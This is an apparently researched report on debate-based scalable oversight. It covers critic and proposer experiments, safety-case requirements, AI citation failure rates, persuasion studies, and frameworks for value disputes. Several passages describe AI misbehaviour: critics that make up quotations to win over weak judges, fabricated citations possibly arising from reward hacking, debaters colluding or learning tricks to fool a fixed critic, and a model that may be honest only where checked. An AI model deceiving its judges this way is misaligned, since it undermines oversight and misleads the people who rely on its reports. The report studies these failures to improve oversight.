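Developers might prefer to leave the critic untrained if trained critics cause so much trouble. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, tested this in 2026 using *best-of-N*, a substitute for training that takes less compute. This method generates many responses and keeps the one the judge scores highest.

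For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model then read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was right. For every solution, the critic picks the most damaging of m critiques. The proposer then picks whichever of n solutions does best against its chosen critique. Raising n imitates more training for the proposer, and raising m does the same for the critic.

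The researchers didn't need to generate new responses for each setting. In a pool of N solutions, the one ranked kth from the bottom is the best of n random draws with probability (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution is the best draw about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single random pick.

An invented example shows how a critic could help without any training. The table gives the judge's probability that each of two solutions is right.

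| What the judge has read | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| The solution only | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The solution and an average critique | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The solution and the most damaging critique | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Without a critique, the proposer does best by offering the wrong solution. An average critique is enough to make the correct solution the better choice, and the most damaging critique increases its advantage.

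The real results followed a similar pattern. The main experiment used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters. On the programming problems, selecting harder for the judge's approval raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed that effect, and choosing the strongest critique instead of a random one made almost no difference on any task. A rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better.

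Arcadia Alignment calls the result on stronger critics inconclusive, because the estimates are too noisy to detect a small benefit. The effect also varied between questions, which the average doesn't show. Choosing a stronger critique helped on five of the ten programming problems, because the stronger critiques more often identified an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the strongest critique didn't identify such an input, and choosing it made the outcome worse.

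One of the successful critiques contains a mistake. The program under attack used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. The critic tested it on three points in a line, starting from the middle, and said the formula gave 6 when the answer should be 4. The judge's probability that the program was right dropped to 0.0. The formula is wrong here, but the correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. In training, the critic's mistake would do no harm, since the program deserved to lose, but in review, a reader who believed the critique would have replaced one wrong number with another.

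A follow-up comment on the study found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while selecting the most hostile critiques mostly had little effect. Someone reviewing a single analysis could apply this by collecting several independent critiques and seeing which objections recur.

In preliminary DeepMind experiments, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues got no better results with a fixed, untrained critic than with no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. Best-of-N can't settle the disagreement, because it selects among solutions to one question at a time. In a long training run, the proposer can learn a trick that fools the same fixed critic on every question. I expect this to become more of a problem as training continues, but the direct evidence is limited to preliminary runs.

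### Training the prover and the estimator

Prover-estimator debate has the strongest theoretical answer to obfuscated arguments, but the first attempt to train models on it failed. In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) used two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is very small by current standards. The prover split claims about long stories into sub-claims, the estimator gave each a probability, and larger commercial models decided whether the final sub-claims were true.

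After every round of debates, the researchers trained the estimator to lower its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability it assigns to a claim and the claim's truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). An estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25. Every fifth round, they also trained the prover, rewarding it for finding sub-claims that the estimator got wrong.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's reward was mostly negative, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In one transcript, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator put all of them near 50%.

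The abstract describes strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the measurements mainly show two models failing to learn. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what this kind of training can teach, and don't think their results refute the theory. The size of the models is a simpler explanation. According to Irving, one of the protocol's designers, one of its requirements is that the prover know how to answer the claims correctly, and a model that can't produce relevant sub-claims falls far short of that. The debates were also too shallow to contain an obfuscated argument, so the experiment didn't test the protocol's main advantage.

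### What a safety case based on debate needs

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out what such an argument would need if developers relied on debate training: debate itself, guarantees about exploration, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. Hilton and colleagues argue that debate would then solve *outer alignment*, meaning that the reward would favour the behaviour people want, in this case honest answers.

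Exploration is on the list because training can only reward what a model tries. If neither debater tries a better strategy, training can seem to have found the best strategies when it hasn't. This may have happened in the DeepMind runs. Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from different stages of training and found that both had mostly stopped improving by about 40% of the way through. Yet the same model learned to solve more problems when it was trained with true answers. The researchers don't know why the debaters stopped improving before reaching that level.

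No training experiment has yet tested obfuscated arguments properly. Irving has written that oversight experiments since the original trials were too underpowered to detect the problem, and wants datasets built to test for it.

Human input matters because debaters learn to satisfy the final judge even where it is mistaken. No person judged the DeepMind debates. Kenton and colleagues expect that future training will also use earlier models to judge later ones, while people design the rules and audit the results. Those audits would have to catch any errors the judging model makes consistently.

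Even a reward that always favoured honesty would not guarantee an honest system, since a model could learn to be honest only where it expects a judge to check. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of whether training can overcome bad intentions by instructing the proposer to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. The proposer complied at first, and even mentioned in one solution that it was supposed to be wrong. After training, it ignored the instruction and solved problems about as well as usual. The same happened when it trained without a critic, though debate again reached a higher peak. But training can override an instruction in a prompt much more easily than an aim that a model has acquired in training, and the researchers left that harder case for later work.

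A judge's verdicts are informative only if both debaters are trying to win. Models that were already misaligned before training could instead collude to fool the judge, so Kenton and colleagues assume that training begins with models that aren't yet inclined to collude. A safety case would need to support that assumption with evidence, which debate training can't provide.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on far abler systems

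People disagree sharply about whether any of this could work for systems much more capable than humans. In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. According to the published record, *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that superalignment, the alignment of such systems, is probably "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

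In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, however, Irving said that none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale, that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution, and that the time to slow AI development down is now. Irving expects an abrupt change when systems pass human ability and doubts that good behaviour will carry over by itself. One reason is that Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions but readily wrote racist poems after the team trained it on poetry.

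Irving's disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about whether people can find better methods in time. Resolution, a research organisation that Irving co-founded, plans to write mathematical models of superintelligent systems, work out which oversight protocols fail in them, and design small experiments that reproduce those failures. AI companies could then take the protocols that did not fail and test them on their own models.

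The plan relies on theory and small experiments to reveal problems that current models don't yet show. Irving's example is that people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points, but today's models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning. The DeepMind debates had at most three turns.

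## Whether cited sources keep the exchange informative

Some of the critics that Google DeepMind trained made up quotations to win over a weak judge. An obvious safeguard is to make both sides cite their sources and quote them exactly. This would bring a debate closer to the economic models in which parties can withhold evidence but can't fake it, though how much closer depends on what someone checks.

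Suppose the residents' system quotes the traffic study to support its figure of four minutes saved per trip. The council member might want to know four things about the quotation, each harder to establish than the last.

| Check | What it would establish here | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | There is such a traffic study | A program, with a person to look into whatever it can't find |
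| The quotation is exact | The quoted words are in the study | A program that has the full text |
| The passage supports the claim | The passage is about time saved per trip | A judge who reads the passage |
| The passage fairly represents the evidence | The rest of the study points the same way | An opponent who has read the rest |

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) divides the errors in legal briefs similarly. A free lookup tool can catch a citation to a case that doesn't exist. If the case is real but doesn't support the point, someone has to read it carefully to catch the error. If the brief leaves out a strong argument, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice.

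### Verified quotations in the hidden-text debates

In Michael and colleagues' debates, where the judge couldn't read the story, each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted exact quotations and listed them in story order. Khan and colleagues gave language models a similar tool, which compared each quotation with the story and labelled it verified or unverified. They instructed the judge to trust only the verified ones.

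Khan and colleagues then tested the tool's effect, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was least accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote, more accurate when they could do both, and most accurate when they could only quote. Quotations made lying harder, while the prose around them helped the side with the wrong answer. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a feedback form, 81% said they mostly used quotes to decide.

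A quotation-only rule suits questions about stories better than it suits a cost-benefit analysis, which needs arithmetic and inference. Even with stories, in 26% of the mistakes human judges made after debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Model judges also sometimes accepted quotations labelled as unverified, despite their instructions, so deleting such quotations would be safer than labelling them.

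Exact quotation also gave judges little protection from a dishonest speaker with no opponent. Michael and colleagues' consultants quoted more of the story per round than their debaters did (402 characters compared with 362), yet judges were less accurate after consultancies than after debates. In 52% of the mistakes after consultancy, and 74% in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Judges could ask for evidence on the other side, but when a consultant produced none, they couldn't tell whether the evidence didn't exist or the consultant was hiding it.

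An opponent who has read the story can settle that doubt only by finding the right passage. In 67% of the mistakes after Khan and colleagues' debates, the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly.

### How often AI citations fail

In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references that OpenAI's models supplied for short literature reviews. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). Models with web search now cite mostly real pages, but those pages often don't support the claims they are cited for.

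In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports on 130 questions. A program followed the links, and a language model compared each claim with the page cited for it. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
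| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column may be too pessimistic, because the program applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage and the checking model counted uncertain cases as failures. But when Onweller and colleagues let the models make up to 150 searches and other tool calls instead of two, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A council member might reasonably expect a report based on more searches to be better supported.

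More recent systems also overstate what their sources show. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six of them real papers and asked whether anyone had already studied a given question. The systems made 38 claims that a paper came close to matching the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of them. When the systems checked these claims themselves, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept nine of the 12 correct ones. A second look by a model can therefore do much, but not all, of the third check. People don't fully agree on this check either. For *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers altered legal citations so that they would no longer support the text, and human reviewers agreed in 84% to 88% of cases that the altered citations didn't support it.

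Invented web addresses are easier to deal with. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked between 296 and 11,309 links from each of ten systems. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By that measure, the systems invented 3% to 13% of their links. When three newer models answered 435 questions with a link-checking program available, fewer than 1% of their final links were confirmed dead. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, often because a site blocked it or charged for access.

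In a separate test by Rao and colleagues, medicine was one of the fields with the highest rates of broken links. In answers to medical questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links didn't work, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the broken links led to pages that had once existed.

Published medical papers contain far fewer invented references, but the number is growing. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* that checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 invented ones, about one in 24,000. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The audit doesn't prove that AI invented them all.

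Nobody knows how many court filings AI helped to write, so the share of them that contain invented material can't be calculated. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a database of court cases involving such material, had logged 2,334 by November 2026. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the quarterly number fell from 462 at the start of the year to 376 in the third quarter, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI tools. As recently as June, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) had described the number as growing steadily, based on more than 1,000 filings.

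Expert readers often miss invented references because they don't look for them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analysed 100 such references in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted after three to five reviewers read each one. Any of the reviewers could have searched for the titles, but an advocate who wants to discredit the other side has a much better reason to do so.

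Programs that check references make many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. The program that caught the most faulty references, 32 of the 33, also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. At the same error rates, if only one reference in 100 were faulty, about 98% of its warnings would be false. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports that about 0.14% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were invented, correcting the 17% reported in an earlier version of the paper. If a program can't find a source, then, the party that cited it should have a chance to produce it.

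### An accurate quotation from an unrepresentative year

A quotation can pass the first three checks and still mislead. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a conservative German newspaper's report on a poll about the broadcaster ARD. The newspaper reported that only half of those surveyed considered ARD's programmes politically balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left. Both figures were accurate, but it left out the 19% who thought ARD was conservative. Readers tend to mind such omissions less than outright falsehoods, so omissions are less risky for the writer.

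Now suppose the traffic study estimates how much time the charge would have saved on an average trip in each of four years.

| Year | Minutes saved per trip |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.5 |
| 2023 | 4.0 |
| 2024 | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 2.6 |

The residents' system quotes the study: "In 2023, the charge would have saved an average of four minutes per trip." The study exists, the quotation is exact, and it supports the four-minute figure used to calculate the 28 million. A council member who looked up the page would find nothing wrong.

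The retailers' system replies, citing a sentence on another page of the study, that a bridge was closed for most of 2023 and its traffic went through the centre. It adds that the average for the other three years was 2.5 minutes. At that average, with 60 million trips and an hour valued at 7, the time savings fall from 28 million to 17.5 million, and the net benefit of 10 million becomes a loss of 0.5 million.

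The residents' system should be able to answer, because the reply is selective too. Bridges sometimes close, and a charge is worth more when they do. The charge breaks even at about 2.57 minutes per trip, which it would reach if a year like 2023 occurred once every 21 years. The council member can now ask the city's engineers how often the bridge is likely to need major repairs, which is far easier to answer than whether the whole analysis is right.

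No program could have found this problem by examining the quotation, because the problem was what the quotation left out. A neutral reader with enough time could have found it, but the retailers' system had a reason to look for it. The system also needed the whole study. If the residents' group had released only the page it quoted, the retailers could have objected that the figure came from a single year but couldn't have shown that the year was unusual.

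The judge also has to use the available evidence on both sides. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four language models 150 claims that the dataset labeled as having mixed evidence. The models could answer "conflicting" and were instructed not to reduce such cases to a yes or no, but they still chose a side for 21% to 48% of the claims. One was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear tight-fitting masks for long periods.

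Xu asked two of these models separately whether the evidence was two-sided, and they identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly taken a side. A judge should therefore probably write down what the evidence on each side shows before giving a verdict. This is only a partial remedy, and Xu did not independently confirm the labels.

### More facts, more persuasion, less accuracy

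A demand for evidence can also encourage advocates to flood the judge with it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

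Hackenburg and colleagues also assessed the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, using a model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the conditions most favourable to persuasion, conversations averaged 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

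The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to make up information increased its inaccurate claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion, and adding the number of inaccurate ones did not improve the prediction. So a rule that removed every false claim might leave much of the advantage of making many claims, and an advocate could get that advantage from accurate but selective quotations.

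These conversations had no opponent, and people were changing their views on policy rather than deciding a question with a known answer. An opponent limited to a short reply would have to leave most of the 22 claims unchallenged. Limiting the number of claims would help the opponent more than requiring a source for each one.

### When checking a few claims makes the verdict worse

In a 2026 experiment, letting judges check some of the debaters' claims made the judges less accurate. The debates concerned three invented worlds, each with a page-long description that only the debaters could read. In three debates on each of 106 questions, one copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, argued for a right answer and another copy argued for a wrong one. The judge could ask another model whether the description supported particular statements from the debate. The table shows how often the dishonest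 side won.

| Checks allowed | Larger judge (70B) | Smaller judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

The larger judge's errors came mostly from wrong answers by the checking model. In one debate, the judge asked whether the description stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description confirmed the payment but didn't mention whether the penalty was disputed. The checking model should have replied that the text didn't address this, but it answered no, which made an essentially true claim by the honest side look like a lie.

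The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side and took the confirmation as a reason to believe that side's conclusion. A true statement that fits both answers equally well should not change the judge's mind. Suppose a judge is 80% sure the honest side is right, which is odds of 4 to 1, and wrongly treats each irrelevant confirmation as 3-to-1 evidence for the other side. One confirmation reduces the odds to 4 to 3, or 57%. A second reduces them to 4 to 9, or 31%, so the judge now rules for the dishonest side.

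The larger judge was almost always right without any checks, so it had little room to improve. The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, and some of the smaller judge's changes could be due to chance. Still, both mechanisms could easily affect people. A council member who checks the length of the traffic study and finds that the retailers' system described it correctly may trust that system more about the bridge.

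In the theorems about debate, a single check can be enough because an opponent chooses what to check. The judge in this experiment made that choice without knowing which claims mattered. The judge would do better to let each side nominate one of its opponent's claims to check and state how the answer would change the result. The check should also return the passage itself instead of a yes or no, so that the judge can see that only "without dispute" was missing.

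### What a citation rule needs

Simply requiring citations could backfire, because a model without a source may invent one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found some evidence of this in law. Models invented citations less often in law than in other fields, except when the prompt indicated that citations were expected. The evidence is weak because this reversal occurred only on questions with no correct citation, and many legal citations were impossible to verify. Still, it is easy to let a system state that it has no source for a claim, and the judge can then discount the claim.

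Both advocates need the complete source, including any data behind it, early enough to search it before the debate. The judge needs a saved copy with each quotation shown in place on the page, since links can stop working and a sentence can mean something different out of context.

The expected penalty for misquotation has to exceed the expected gain. Suppose a false citation gains an advocate *g* if nobody notices and loses it *L* if somebody does, and the chance of detection is *p*. The advocate expects to lose by cheating if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*g*. A program that has the source will catch nearly every inexact quotation. If *p* is 0.99, a penalty of just over a hundredth of the gain is enough. If the words are exact but don't support the claim, *p* might be only 0.5, and the penalty has to exceed the whole gain. An AI system has no money or reputation to lose, so the penalty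 must fall on its client, who could have the claim struck out or be made to pay the opponent's costs. Courts already impose similar penalties. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a lawyer from a case over fictitious citations and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

The penalty should apply to false descriptions of a source as well as to invented quotations. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents pointed out invented quotations in a brief. The lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A program that checks quotations only by matching words would have accepted the new version.

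Penalties work less well against selective quotation, because people can often disagree about whether an omission was misleading. The residents had an argument for counting the year of the bridge closure, and a rule that punished them for quoting it would also discourage honest advocates from quoting anything disputed. A right of reply fits this problem better. The opponent could place one passage from the same source beside each quotation that a figure depends on, and the first side could respond once. An equal limit on the number of quotations would stop the richer side from adding so many that the reply goes unnoticed.

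Even with all of this, neither system would cite a study that hurts both clients, such as the one on the parking tax. So the council member would also need a way to ask for sources that neither side had cited.

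## Whether stated value premises help when there is no correct answer

The two advocates can still disagree about the congestion charge even if both quote their sources fairly and accept every figure in the analysis. The residents' system cites the 10 million a year that the city gains, while the retailers' system cites the 12 million that low-income drivers lose. Both statements are true, so neither side has a reason to back down, and the traffic study can't settle the disagreement.

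Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) gives the example of a dispute over taxes. One side wants to raise them to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Each side accepts that the other's policy would work as intended, and both value equality and enterprise. They disagree only about which matters more. Such an argument can go on indefinitely, or until a judge ends it by applying their own weighting of the two values, perhaps without noticing.

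### What a stated weight changes

The residents' analysis adds up costs and benefits in money, which implicitly gives a loss to a low-income driver the same weight as an equal loss to anyone else. If the residents' system states this premise, and the retailers' system states that it counts losses to low-income drivers double, each can check the other's result, which is plus 10 million with equal weights and minus 2 million with double weight. The two systems then agree on every fact, and both can see that their results differ only because of the weight.

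Stating the weight also shows which facts are worth arguing about. If low-income drivers bear *L* million of the 30 million in costs, and their losses have weight *w*, the net benefit is 10 − (*w* − 1)*L*. When *w* is 1, *L* does not affect the result, so a council member who weighs everyone equally can ignore any dispute about how many low-income drivers enter the zone. When *w* is 2, the charge breaks even if *L* is 10, so the same dispute could decide the vote.

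The formula can also help find a compromise. Suppose the city gives low-income drivers a rebate of 3 million a year and charges other drivers 3 million more. If the rebate costs nothing to run and doesn't affect traffic, *L* falls to 9. The charge then nets 10 million with equal weights and 1 million with double weight, so council members who disagree about fairness could all vote for it.

None of this shows which weight is right. If five council members use weights of 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3, the original charge passes three to two, because it breaks even at a weight of about 1.83 and three members use weights below that. Researchers usually score debates by how often the judge finds the correct answer, but this question has no correct answer.

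### Arguments that survive every ranking

Bench-Capon's *value-based argumentation framework* formally models disputes like this. It consists of a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which, and a set of values. Each argument promotes one value. An *audience* is a ranking of the values. If argument X attacks argument Y, the attack succeeds unless the audience ranks Y's value above X's, so an attack always succeeds when both arguments promote the same value.

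To find out what a particular audience should accept, one proceeds as follows:

1. Remove every attack that fails for that audience.
2. Accept each argument that no remaining argument attacks.
3. Reject each argument that an accepted argument attacks, and remove it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no arguments are left.

Each ranking gives exactly one result, as long as no arguments promoting the same value attack one another in a circle. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it and *subjectively acceptable* if only some do.

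In the main example, a legal puzzle, a diabetic named Hal loses his insulin through no fault of his own, so he enters Carla's house while she is out and takes some of hers. One argument is that people may use another's property to save their lives. A second is that taking the insulin violates Carla's property rights, and a third is that it doesn't if Hal compensates her. A fourth is that he shouldn't have to pay, because nobody should die for being poor. Every audience accepts that Hal may take the insulin, but only an audience that ranks property above life insists on compensation.

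Part of the congestion dispute can have the same structure.

| Argument | Value | Attacks | Audience that ranks time first | Audience that ranks fairness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The city should adopt the charge, because it saves time. | Time | – | Accepts | Accepts |
| B. The charge is unfair to low-income drivers. | Fairness | A | Accepts | Rejects |
| C. The city should pay those drivers a rebate, which makes the charge fair. | Fairness | B | Rejects | Accepts |
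| D. A rebate would bring some of the traffic back. | Time | C | Accepts | Accepts |

For the audience that ranks time first, D defeats C, so nothing defeats B. But B can't defeat A, because A promotes the higher value. For the audience that ranks fairness first, D can't defeat C, and C defeats B. Both audiences therefore accept the charge and disagree only about the rebate.

The retailers' system can also use the model to decide where to attack. It needs an argument about time, because one about fairness won't move someone who ranks time first. If the charge pushes cars onto the ring road and adds more travel time there than it saves in the centre, that defeats A for both audiences. In an earlier paper, *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), Bench-Capon worked out where a party should add an argument to change the result. The way to overturn an argument that every audience accepts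 is to attack it, or an argument that defends it, with one that promotes the same value.

The residents' system would then have to reply with facts, such as measured speeds on the ring road. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience ranks highest, because rejecting a fact to protect a value is wishful thinking. But if the fact is uncertain, two factual claims conflict, and listeners can believe whichever suits them. Bench-Capon therefore recommends resolving factual disputes before trying to persuade anyone about values.

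Fewer conclusions may survive when more values are involved. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, give an example with six arguments about a city development project, two each about sustainability, economics and traffic. The three values can be ranked in six ways. Each argument survives under at least one ranking, but only the two about traffic survive under all six. Ten values would have more than 3.6 million rankings, and no known method can quickly check in every case whether an argument survives them all. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve only a few values, often just two.

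A more serious limitation for policy analysis is that a ranking is too coarse. A council member with a weight of 1.5 and another with a weight of 2 both give extra importance to losses by low-income drivers. The charge's net value is plus 4 million under the first weight and minus 2 million under the second, but a ranking of time and fairness can't express the difference. The model also assumes that the parties agree on which arguments attack which, but the retailers' system could deny that a rebate makes the charge fair.

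### A court for facts alone

In 1967 the physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution that would rule on the facts in a policy dispute and leave the values to others. Journalists later named it the *science court*. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) describes its three principles: separate the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political part, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 Kantrowitz added cross-examination. A task force under President Ford then designed a procedure in which scientists on each side would submit statements of fact and challenge the other side's. The court would publish the statements nobody contested, its findings on the contested ones, and a list of questions it had no basis to answer.

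Critics replied that facts and values don't separate so neatly. Earl Callen argued that the court's first step, isolating the facts, was unlikely to work. Barry Casper argued that choosing which questions matter generally depends on political and value judgements. He also considered separating out the facts undesirable, because they matter only in combination with other considerations. The leaders of major scientific societies endorsed a trial run, but political support faded after Ford lost the 1976 election, and nobody ever tested the court at full scale.

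Two decades later, Kantrowitz (1995) was still defending the idea in *The Separation of Facts and Values*. A US government report had dismissed the science court because scientific and policy issues probably couldn't be separated, and he replied that "you can better separate facts and values if you try". He also argued that officials who mix the two can hide the differences between their own values and the public's.

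Small trials give this answer some support. The sociologist Allan Mazur, a member of Ford's task force, describes them in *The Science Court* (1993). In one, Mazur refereed a dispute over whether high-voltage power lines were a health hazard. The leading scientists on each side had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Mazur asked the scientists who warned of a hazard for a list of factual claims and sent it to their opponents, who objected that the claims were vague and untestable. The first group revised the list, and the opponents generally found it much better. Mazur stopped there because he was satisfied that the scientists could isolate the factual issues. Kantrowitz also held informal hearings at two universities, on subjects including the chemicals that had leaked at Love Canal in New York State.

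Mazur reports that separating facts from policy was never a serious problem in these trials. The experts disagreed about fewer facts than expected, and the most useful results were a list of facts that both sides accepted and a shorter list of those still in dispute. The available evidence could never resolve the remaining disputes. Mazur concluded that the court needed only a referee to help the two sides write the lists, rather than judges.

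Mazur had helped design the procedure, and the trials were closer to university seminars than to court hearings, so this is modest evidence. It also doesn't address Casper's point about who chooses the questions. "How much faster will traffic move?" and "How much will low-income drivers pay?" are both factual questions, but a court that considered only the first would help the residents. Letting each side nominate an equal number of questions would reduce this problem. Figures such as the value of an hour combine measurements with value choices, so these would also need to be separated.

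Two AI systems could draw up Mazur's lists quickly and cheaply, but their clients might not want them to. In every trial, the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be pushed. A city that has already decided to introduce a charge has little to gain from taking part.

### Agreeing on a framework beforehand

The economist Robin Hanson would let a language model judge the policy itself, after the two sides agree on how to evaluate it. He set out a draft process in *LLM-judged policy debates*, a July 2026 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. The two debaters agree on a policy claim and a model to judge it. The debaters and the model each write an initial position of up to about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources, and the model responds with its own analysis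 and an updated position. After three such rounds, the model's last position is the verdict.

Hanson argues that language models usually repeat conventional wisdom when asked about a policy, even though they have learned many of the expert findings that conflict with it. The debaters are supposed to point out those conflicts, and Hanson thinks three rounds should be enough to make the model account for them. Because the model records a position after every round, readers could also see which analysis changed its verdict.

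Hanson suggests training the model beforehand on a framework everyone accepts, such as economic efficiency, so that the debaters don't have to argue about it again. Economic efficiency is a value premise that normally counts a unit of money the same whoever gains or loses it, which sets *w* at 1. On the agreed figures, the congestion charge would then pass, and the debaters could spend all their time on the traffic study. But anyone who gives double weight to low-income drivers would have lost before the debate began. The retailers would have good reason to reject the efficiency framework and the residents to insist on it, so the two sides would argue about which framework to use. It would serve the council member better if the model judged the same evidence under both weights and published both verdicts.

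The post doesn't report a trial. One reader objected that models are too easy to manipulate, so the debates would become a contest of magic phrases. Another objected that people on all sides already accuse language models of bias, and that such accusations can't be refuted because nobody can trace how a model reached its verdict.

### How models judge questions without a correct answer

Evidence on model judges supports the second reader's worry. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether particular immigration policies are good for America. They tested five models in three roles: answering the question directly, judging two opposing answers, and judging a three-round debate. In every role, the model could stay neutral or declare a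 tie.

The models were mostly neutral when they answered directly, but usually took a side when they judged. On controversial questions, the share of neutral responses was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when a model compared two answers, and 35 to 75 points lower when it judged a debate. There were a few exceptions, such as two models that were more neutral after debates about ambiguous everyday stories.

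Part of the drop may come from the change of task. A judge who says that one side argued better isn't necessarily endorsing its view, and Radharapu and colleagues found that judges paid attention to the quality of the reasoning and presentation. But the debates don't seem to have decided the outcome, because the share of ties depended much more on the judge than on the debaters. Swapping in different debater models changed that share by at most seven percentage points, while changing the judge moved it from about 10% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to about 63% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Judges often applied values that nobody had stated, such as preferring whichever action saved more lives.

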